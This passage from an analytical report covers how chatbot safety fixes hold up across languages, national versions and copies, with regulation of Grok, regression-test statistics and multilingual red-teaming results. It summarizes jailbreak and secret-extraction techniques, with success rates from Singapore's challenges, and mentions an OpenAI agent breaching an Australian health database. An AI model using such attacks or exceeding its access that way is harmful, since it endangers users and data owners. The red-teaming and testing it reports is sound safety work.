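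Ofcom also wrote that the company had restricted images of real people in revealing clothing there in January. If those restrictions were already in place when Reuters tested the chatbot, they worked badly. Ofcom had not yet decided whether X broke the law. In July the British MP Jess Asato asked the High Court to order permanent safeguards in Grok, according to *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (Stanciuc, 2026).

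In the United States, a company can geoblock a feature in a single state. Minnesota's law against AI tools that undress people in images took effect on August 1, with penalties of up to $500,000 for each unlawful use. xAI sued, arguing that the law violates free speech because it could cover innocent edits, such as pictures of people in swimsuits or shirtless men. The company also told the court that it would limit Grok's image editing for users in Minnesota, according to IBTimes UK's *Court Rejects Musk's xAI Bid To Block 'AI Child Porn' Ban* (2026). FOX 9's *Minnesota's AI nudification ban remains in effect after legal challenge from xAI* (2026) reports that a judge has twice refused to suspend the law while the case continues.

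The newest rule, which took effect across the European Union on December 2, bans marketing, putting into service or using AI systems that digitally undress people without their consent, according to Antena 3's *UE interzice aplicațiile care „dezbracă” oameni, după scandalul „deepfake”-urilor generate de Grok*. The European Commission's investigation of X, which began in January, was still open on December 3. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) doubts that Europe needed a new ban more than enforcement of its existing law. That law already requires X to assess the risks of its service, but none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok.

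Vergnolle also found that Grok comes in three variants, each either part of X's own service or a related system. The problem in the first premise therefore also arises within one company, often in one language. A regulator that obtains a fix for Grok has to ask the company which variants it covers.

### A weaker answer in Persian

In all these cases, a company or government announced a rule. A chatbot that answers differently in two languages is harder to judge when nobody has announced one.

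The Anti-Defamation League, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, documented such a difference in March 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran. For its report *Lost in Translation* (2026), researchers sent ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok eight questions about the war and antisemitism, in English and in Persian. They concluded that every chatbot named and rejected antisemitism less readily in Persian than in English.

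One question used a Persian adjective that translates as "Jewlike". In English, Gemini called the term an antisemitic trope or declined to answer, but in Persian it mostly discussed national interests and military strategy. When the researchers asked whether Trump was a puppet for the Jews, Grok firmly rejected the idea in English, but one of its Persian answers rejected it only in the "simple, conspiracy-driven sense", which implies it could be true in another sense.

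The evidence is limited. Eight questions on one subject can't show how chatbots behave in Persian generally. ADL reports 800 answers, but asking four chatbots eight questions ten times in each of two languages would give 640, so the report either contains an error or leaves out part of the method. The researchers read the Persian answers in machine translation, and a native speaker checked a sample of 20. The researchers compared the answers by close reading and published no failure rates. ADL also has an interest in the result, although it is open about applying a Western framework.

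The best argument that the Persian answers reflect a legitimate local standard concerns "Jewlike", which is common in everyday Persian. ADL points out that Persian speakers understand the word as derogatory, so it is offensive in Persian as well as in translation. But a Persian speaker may still find it strange if a chatbot stops to explain a familiar word, and people could reasonably disagree about whether it should comment every time.

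Other differences are plainly faults. ChatGPT gave nearly 300 links in its English answers and none in its Persian answers. Some Persian answers described American involvement in a war with Iran as a future possibility, although Americans had already died in it.

People who share a language may also live in different countries. Persian speakers in Los Angeles get the same Persian answers as those in Iran, although Iran's laws don't apply to them. To set a separate standard for Iran, a company would have to base it on location or make a distinct Iranian version, and none of the four companies is known to have done either for these answers.

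ADL's results don't quite show a failed fix either, because ADL didn't compare the chatbots before and after safety training. ADL itself suggests that the firm English answers may have come from ordinary English text, in which writers more often explain and reject antisemitic ideas. The most likely explanation is that good behavior in English carried over only partly to Persian, and that the Persian answers generally lacked up-to-date information. That would fit the finding by Oppong and colleagues that changing the language affected models much more than changing the cultural setting.

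A better test would use many more questions, including some about prejudice against other groups and some about neutral subjects. Native speakers would rate the original answers without knowing which chatbot wrote them. The tester could also ask each chatbot directly, in Persian, whether "Jewlike" is antisemitic. If it answers yes, it can recognize the term as antisemitic but doesn't mention this unprompted. If Persian answers about football are just as thin as those about antisemitism, the problem has little to do with safety.

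### What companies let a national version change

ChatGPT's weaker Persian answers would count as a fault under OpenAI's published rules, which say that localization may not change the substance or balance of the facts. The rules have two levels. One is a short list of red lines that OpenAI applies to every use of its models, including national versions it develops with governments. The red lines forbid helping with severe harms such as terrorism, persecution and mass surveillance, or using the models to erode participation in civic life.

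OpenAI's promises to give balanced facts and disclose omissions cover products it offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the company also promises never to use standing instructions in those products to compromise objectivity on purpose. The red lines still apply when a ministry builds its own chatbot on an OpenAI model, but the promise to disclose omissions apparently doesn't.

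Had XiaoIce followed OpenAI's consumer rules, it could still have left out the Tiananmen massacre if the law required it, but it would have had to tell the user about the omission. A government that doesn't want people to notice its censorship would probably reject such a chatbot.

Musk stated a simpler principle in January, writing that Grok should obey the laws of any given country or state. This treats a law against sexual images of children the same as a law against mocking a president. It also gives no protection against harms that no law covers. Ofcom's difficulty with the standalone service shows that even a country with a recent online safety law can have gaps in its law.

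### One standard or several

People who favor one worldwide standard can point to victims such as those of Grok's image editing. A woman is just as humiliated whether the person who edited her photo to undress her was in London or in a country with no law against it, so her protection shouldn't depend on where that person was. The best reply is that this argument works only for harms on which people broadly agree. For anything else, a worldwide standard lets a few employees of an American company decide what everyone else may ask.

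A single standard may also help a company resist censorship. If the company never tailors political answers to a country, it can tell a government that it has no system for doing so. But the government can then block the whole service, and users would lose the chatbot's help with homework and medical questions as well as its political answers. Some of them would be better off with a chatbot that openly omits one subject.

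The main argument for local standards is self-government. Germany punishes Holocaust denial and the United States generally protects it as speech, and both countries reached their positions through legislatures and courts that citizens can influence. A company has little authority to overrule either country. But many laws don't express what citizens want. Chinese users never voted on what XiaoIce could discuss, for example, so a company can't treat every legal demand as a local value.

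Local standards also prevent the strictest laws from spreading. Suppose 50 countries each forbid one subject that the other 49 allow. A company that applies every ban everywhere blocks 50 subjects for all its users, while one that applies each ban locally blocks one subject in each country. Defenders of a worldwide standard can answer that the company could apply worldwide only the refusals it would choose without any law, and use geoblocks for the rest.

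That answer seems right, and it supports a common minimum of refusals with local additions. Every version would refuse requests that could gravely harm people, such as those for poison recipes or for sexual images of real people without their consent. Local teams would add dangers the original developer didn't know about, like the false claims about sky lanterns in the test by Tasawong and colleagues, and many of these additions would be useful everywhere. The company would limit political restrictions to the country that demands them, disclose them, and reject the worst of them even if it loses that country's market. The fourth premise holds fairly well for refusals in the common minimum but poorly for political ones.

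### When a geoblock only moves the harm

A geoblock depends on where the user appears to be, so it suits cases where the harm falls on the user or where a law governs what people in one country may see. Britain's restriction on pornography in Grok is an example, because it aims to protect British children from seeing it. Some will hide their location, but continued access in France doesn't make children in Britain less safe.

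A geoblock can also limit the reach of a bad rule. If xAI had to stop Grok from mocking Erdoğan in Turkey, blocking the jokes only for users there would let people elsewhere still read them.

A geoblock is the wrong tool when the user harms somebody else. Suppose 100 people want Grok to undress photographs of women in Ireland, and 70 of these users live there. If ten of the 70 hide their location, a geoblock on Ireland stops only 60. The 30 users abroad and the ten who hide their location still get their pictures, which they can send to the women's classmates or employers in Dublin. If Grok instead refuses these requests everywhere, the remaining risk comes from requests it fails to recognize.

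Minnesota has the same problem on a smaller scale. Someone across the border in Wisconsin can upload a photograph of a Minnesota student, and then only xAI's general safeguards apply. A geoblock is even less effective against dangerous information, because one person outside the blocked country can send it to everyone inside.

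## Keeping fixes in place across many versions

After a company decides what its chatbot should refuse in each country, it still has to keep the fix working there. It has to know which versions of the chatbot exist, apply the fix to each one, and retest each one after every change to its model, instructions or filter. It can fail at any of these steps without noticing.

A company's list of copies can easily be incomplete. After Tencent removed BabyQ from QQ, for example, a test version on its maker's website briefly kept giving the offending answer. Downloaded copies are harder to list because nobody has to report them. In October 2026 Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, warned that malicious users can get round companies' safeguards by downloading open models and running them independently, according to CNA's *Existing safeguards by AI companies insufficient as models grow more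 capable*. A well-meaning firm in Kenya that downloaded a model before the fix will also lack the fix unless it hears about it and acts on it.

A fix can also reach a copy and later disappear. xAI said Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025 followed an update that restored outdated instructions. Business customers sometimes stay on one version of a model so that their product doesn't change unexpectedly, which also keeps out later safety fixes. A useful register would record who runs each copy, which versions of the model, instructions and filter it uses, and when somebody last tested it.

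Companies may skip the testing because an earlier version passed, or because a closely related copy did. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* advises operators not to rely on an old assessment even after a minor update. Results from a related copy are not a reliable guide either. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) compared models on about 3,200 attack prompts. An attack that worked reliably on one model carried over to another model built on the same base 75 percent of the time, but to a model with the same training recipe and a different base only 61 percent of the time.

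### How large a regression test has to be

Regression testing means rerunning old attacks on a new version to check that old faults haven't come back. One test per fault is often enough in ordinary software, because the program does the same thing every time. A chatbot's answers are partly random, so the company has to compare failure rates between versions instead.

Suppose a fix has brought the failure rate in Swahili down to 2 percent, and the company wants to notice if an update raises it to 4 percent. The number of requests it needs for each version is roughly:

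n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates, 0.02 and 0.04. If the company accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, z₁ is 1.96. If it also wants an 80 percent chance of noticing a real rise of this size (80 percent power), z₂ is 0.84. The result is 7.84 × 0.058 ÷ 0.0004, or about 1,140 requests per version.

| Rise in the failure rate | Requests per version, one language | Responses for two versions in ten languages |
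|---|---|---|
| From 2% to 3% | 3,820 | 76,400 |
| From 2% to 4% | 1,140 | 22,800 |
| From 2% to 10% | 135 | 2,700 |

A chatbot can produce 22,800 responses quickly, but people can't check them quickly. At one minute each, the checking would take 380 hours.

Many existing test sets are too small to reliably detect a modest rise in the failure rate. With MultiJail's 315 requests per language, a company would miss a rise from 2 to 4 percent about two times in three. The rate would have to reach about 6.5 percent for the test to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change.

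Testing several languages also produces more false alarms. If nothing has changed and the company runs m independent tests, each with a false alarm rate of α, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

1 − (1 − α)ᵐ

For ten languages tested at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40 percent. The company could use a stricter level of 0.5 percent for each language, but it would then need about 1,930 requests per version, or 38,600 responses in all. It could use fewer requests by keeping the 5 percent level and repeating the test with new requests in any language that raises an alarm. The chance of two false alarms in a row in any of the ten languages is only about 2.5 percent. However, the chance of confirming a real doubling falls from 80 to 64 percent, because the test has to detect it twice.

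The formula assumes that each version gets its own set of requests. The company usually needs fewer requests if it sends the same ones to both versions, because it can then see which answers changed. If 3 percent of the answers change from safe to harmful and 1 percent change the other way, about 780 requests are enough.

The test requests have to differ from one another, however, because a chatbot that fails on a request once is more likely to fail on it again. Ten tries at each of 114 requests therefore give less information than one try at each of 1,140. Hardly anyone could write 1,140 truly different requests for a fault as specific as giving out one recipe involving drain cleaner, so a company may have to settle for a test that detects only a large drop in how well the fix works. The test also needs harmless requests about drain cleaner, to check whether the chatbot wrongly refuses them.

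A company with 80 languages can't test them all equally well. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, suggests full testing in priority languages and a minimum standard in the rest. If the company used 1,140 requests in each of ten languages and 135 in each of the other 70, with two responses per request, it would need 41,700 responses, compared with 182,400 for full testing in all 80. The brief warns that tests of attacks need to cover more languages than ordinary use would suggest, because an attacker can choose any language.

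Test requests also become less reliable over time, because they can leak into training data, sometimes through translations, and a chatbot may then pass because it was trained on them. Frontier Model Forum therefore recommends refreshing tests regularly and keeping them private. But results from a new set of requests can't be compared with the old results. The best solution is probably to keep some old requests, add some new ones, and send the new ones to the old version as well, which is possible only if the company has kept that version.

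Without such overlap, even a large improvement in the score may mean little. MLCommons, a consortium that builds AI benchmarks, measures how much jailbreak attacks raise the rate of unsafe replies. The increase was 19.8 percentage points in an early release of its test and 7.57 points in the next. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) warns against taking the difference as direct evidence of safer models, because the systems, requests, attacks and judges had all changed.

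### Tests by many countries

Few companies have native speakers on staff for every language they serve, but governments can supply them. In 2025 an international network of AI safety institutes ran the multilingual exercise reported in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*. Singapore led it, with participants from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain. They tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B in English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. The full test had 699 requests covering privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, other crime and jailbreaks, but they used only part of it in some languages.

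Human reviewers found 85.1 percent of one model's replies acceptable on average and 73.7 percent of the other's. The report doesn't identify which model got which score. Every language came within about 10 to 15 percent of the English result, and on privacy English scored up to 14 percentage points lower than some of the others.

The exercise also compared the human reviewers with an automatic judge. They disagreed on 18.9 percent of replies in Japanese, 15.0 in Telugu, 10.6 in Mandarin, 8.9 in Farsi, 8.3 in French and 6.7 in Korean. In the other four languages, including Swahili, they disagreed on 5 percent or less, so the judge's reliability didn't simply depend on how much text is available in a language. Some of the variation may come from the reviewers, because most languages had only a few.

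The judge and the human reviewer disagreed most often over replies that began with a warning and then gave harmful help. For example, a user asked about running a DNA test on a lock of hair from a named man. The model mentioned legal and ethical considerations but also explained what the test would require. The judge accepted the reply because of the warning, while the human reviewer rejected it because of the detail.

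The survey *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) cites a study with a similar finding: people and automatic judges agreed notably less in Bengali and Odia than in other languages.

Regression testing takes many more requests when the judge is unreliable. Suppose the judge misses 20 percent of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5 percent of safe ones. If the true failure rate doubles from 2 to 4 percent, the measured rate rises only from 6.5 to 8.0 percent. Detecting that change takes about 4,700 requests per version, compared with 1,140 for a perfect judge. Replacing the judge between versions can also create an apparent regression or hide a real one, so a company that does this should regrade the old answers with the new judge.

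The 2025 exercise tested chatbots at one point in time and reported one run per language after a few consistency checks. The network doesn't appear to have repeated it on newer models, and its later work has concentrated on AI agents. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a joint exercise in English and eight other languages that used two automatic judges instead of one, a lesson from the earlier test. The network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, has also completed guidance for outside evaluators on making results comparable, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

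Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) has organized two regional challenges in which people try to make AI systems fail. In the first, held in person in November 2024, 54 experts from nine countries tested versions of SEA-LION, Claude, Aya and Llama for cultural stereotypes. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) counts 1,335 successful attempts, 69.4 percent of them in regional languages. That share doesn't account for how many attempts people made in each language, so it isn't a failure rate, and some participants may have been more inventive in their own language.

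The second challenge, in January 2026, did measure success per attempt. More than 80 people from 14 countries tried to extract secret text from seven simulated apps, in English and in a regional language. The apps ran on SEA-LION v4 or Gemma 3, each with 27 billion weights. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) gives these success rates:

| Kind of attack | English | Regional languages |
|---|---|---|
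| Hiding the intent in language-specific phrasing | 48.2% | 58.9% |
| Unusual spellings or encodings | 21.6% | 52.5% |
| Appeals to authority, politeness or local custom | 37.6% | 26.3% |
| Disguising the request as a technical task | 46.3% | 47.3% |

The regional versions were much weaker against unusual spellings, about equal against technical disguises, and stronger against social appeals. A company that used a single average would miss this pattern. The differences are rough estimates because each country nominated just five people, who chose their own attacks and worked on the same seven apps in both languages.

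In the most striking example, one participant got the secret from an app on the first attempt in Khmer but needed 58 attempts in English. The June report says the participant used the same prompt in both languages, but an earlier summary, IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), shows different prompts. If the prompts differed, the language may not explain the whole gap.

Participants also found that identical prompts could produce a leak on one try and a refusal on the next. IMDA therefore recommends running each test several times and testing again after updates. Its two challenges can't show whether anything improved between 2024 and 2026, because the first tested models for stereotypes and the second tested apps for leaks.

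### Filters shared by many copies

A filter outside the model is the easiest part to keep up to date. If every copy sends its messages through the same filter, the company can update that filter once for all of them, without retraining any model. In August 2026 Anthropic updated Claude Fable 5's biology filter, which switched users to a less capable model when it flagged a question as risky. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), such switches fell by about 85 percent across its products.

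That update loosened a filter that had been blocking too much. A change like this needs a regression test as much as a new model does, because it could let through something an earlier fix blocked. An error in a shared filter also reaches every copy at once, so a company would do well to try the update on a few copies first.

The main weakness is language. Microsoft trained and tested its filters in only eight languages. Some newer filters are listed as supporting far more, but that doesn't show how often they miss harmful messages in each language. There are few independent measurements of how well the filters in current commercial chatbots work in each language. In July 2026 the Frontier Model Forum wrote that it was still unclear whether safety failures outside English come from the model, the filter or both, and recommended testing the model and the finished product separately.

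Separate tests also reveal losses that a filter would hide. Suppose a company updates its model and its filter at the same time:

| | Harmful answers from the model in Swahili | Share the filter misses | Harmful answers that reach users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the updates | 20% | 30% | 6% |
| After the updates | 40% | 15% | 6% |

A test of the finished product would show no change, even though the model has become twice as likely to give a harmful answer. Users of the company's own chatbot are no worse off, but people who run the new model without the filter are more likely to get harmful answers. If the company later loosens the filter because it blocks too much, its own users will also be more exposed to them.

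### The same attacks on successive versions

Apparently nobody has published a study testing the same attacks on successive versions of a chatbot in several languages. Researchers at the data company Appen came closest in *Same Model, Different Weakness* (Ford, Van Doren and colleagues, 2026). They sent 363 attack scenarios, each in a text-only form and one with an image, to four models in English and Mexican Spanish, and compared the results with English results from the models' predecessors. Professional translators prepared the Spanish requests, and nine native speakers of each language rated the answers. The table shows attack success rates.

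| Older and newer model | Older, English | Newer, English | Newer, Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-5 | 19.2% | 18.1% | 11.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 4.5 | 10.7% | 11.3% | 11.4% |
| Pixtral 12B and Pixtral Large | 62.4% | 50.5% | 32.0% |
| Qwen VL Plus and Qwen Omni | 38.6% | 31.2% | 35.6% |

The paper reports a bigger improvement for GPT, from 19.2 to 14.7 percent, but the first figure is for English alone and the second averages English and Spanish. In English, GPT's overall rate hardly changed. Its rate for text-only attacks fell from 30.1 to 17.7 percent, while its rate for attacks with images rose from 8.4 to 18.6 percent. Moving to the newer model could therefore have made a company's chatbot less safe if its users often send photographs.

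*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, an earlier paper by the same team (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026), covered the same eight models and attacks but reported that GPT's attack success rate had risen. A different set of human raters might explain this, since a slightly stricter panel could reverse a change of about one percentage point. The later paper used nine of 12 available English-speaking raters and counted any rating above "not at all harmful" as a successful attack.

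Neither paper shows whether safety lasts in Spanish, because the older models were never tested in it. The newer models are also only loosely updates of the older ones. Pixtral Large, for example, is much bigger than Pixtral 12B.

*JailMeter* (2026) reran 11 published attack methods on four Llama models and eight GPT models, and found that the attacks generally succeeded less often on newer versions. This suggests that developers are fairly good at keeping known attacks from working again, though the newer models may have been trained on those same attacks and could still be vulnerable to new ones. The paper compares results by model and attack method, not by language.

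*Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026), a study of security flaws in code written by AI, shows why comparing two versions is not enough. The gap between how often the code worked and how often it was secure widened in the middle versions of three model families, then narrowed in the newest. Anyone who compared only the first and last versions would have seen steady improvement. Yearly tests could similarly miss a safety fix that fails for several months and then works again.

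Developers compare versions in the safety reports they publish with new models. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 found that the model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did. The standing instructions on Anthropic's website improved the results, but firms that build on the model with their own instructions might not get that benefit. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 was similar in safety to Opus 4.8. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra safer than GPT-5.6 Sol on difficult requests taken from real use and from human attackers. These overall comparisons don't show how safety changed in individual languages, such as Thai or Swahili, or track any single fix from one version to the next.

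### Who is responsible for a copy

Suppose a Kenyan firm retrains an American company's model on Swahili and offers it through a third company's platform. If the chatbot then tells a user how to make poisonous gas, the developer, the local firm and the platform could each argue that someone else should have prevented it.

The case for holding the developer responsible is that only the developer can repair the original, and one repair there can save hundreds of local firms from having to find the same fault themselves. The developer also tends to learn of a fault first. Singapore's coordinating minister for national security, K. Shanmugam, made this argument in October 2026, after an OpenAI agent had breached an Australian health database. He said governments need details in real time because the companies know what happened, according to The Straits Times' *S’pore asks AI firms for full transparency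 after Australian government hack* (2026). His request concerned agents rather than chatbots, but the same reasoning applies to the Kenyan firm, which can't install a fix it doesn't know about.

The local firm, however, made the last change to the model, speaks the language and knows what the chatbot is for. In GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* (2026), IMDA's Darshini Ramiah says that anyone who develops and deploys an application in several languages needs to adjust and protect it for each one. The article describes a chatbot that the Thai bank Kasikornbank built to explain staff benefits. Testers tried it in Thai, Thai in Roman letters, English and a mixture of English and Thai. After one attack in Thai, it named specific securities in a way that a reader could take for investment advice. The developer of the underlying model could hardly have known that this chatbot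 wasn't supposed to discuss shares.

Small firms may not know how to run such tests. In May 2026 Singapore announced a scheme to accredit companies that test AI systems for others. A co-founder of Vulcan, a company interested in the scheme, told The Straits Times that generic attack prompts are a useful start but not enough, because testers have to adapt them to each application (*New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems*, 2026). Vulcan would profit if firms followed that advice, but the Thai case supports it.

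A platform can see many copies at once, switch one off quickly, and run the same regression test on every copy it hosts, which a single local firm can't do. Microsoft, for example, sells access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic as well as its own. In June it agreed with IMDA to develop ways of testing models, including how safely they work in different languages, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI*. But a platform usually can't repair another company's model, and withdrawing a copy removes it only from the platform's own service. If platforms had to pay for every test, they might drop chatbots in languages with few speakers.

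Each duty should go to whoever can carry it out. The developer should announce its fixes, give local firms a private set of test requests, and keep old versions available for comparison. Whoever changes a copy should test it afterwards, so the Kenyan firm is responsible for refusals lost in retraining. The platform should keep the register of copies and suspend any whose operators ignore a serious fix.

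When something goes wrong, the register and a few tests can help show who was at fault. If the repaired original also gives the recipe in Swahili, the developer's fix never worked in that language. If the original refuses and the copy answers, the next step is to check which version the Kenyan firm started from. If the firm started from the repaired version, it probably lost the fix in retraining. If it started from an older one, who was at fault depends on whether the developer had told the firm about the repair.
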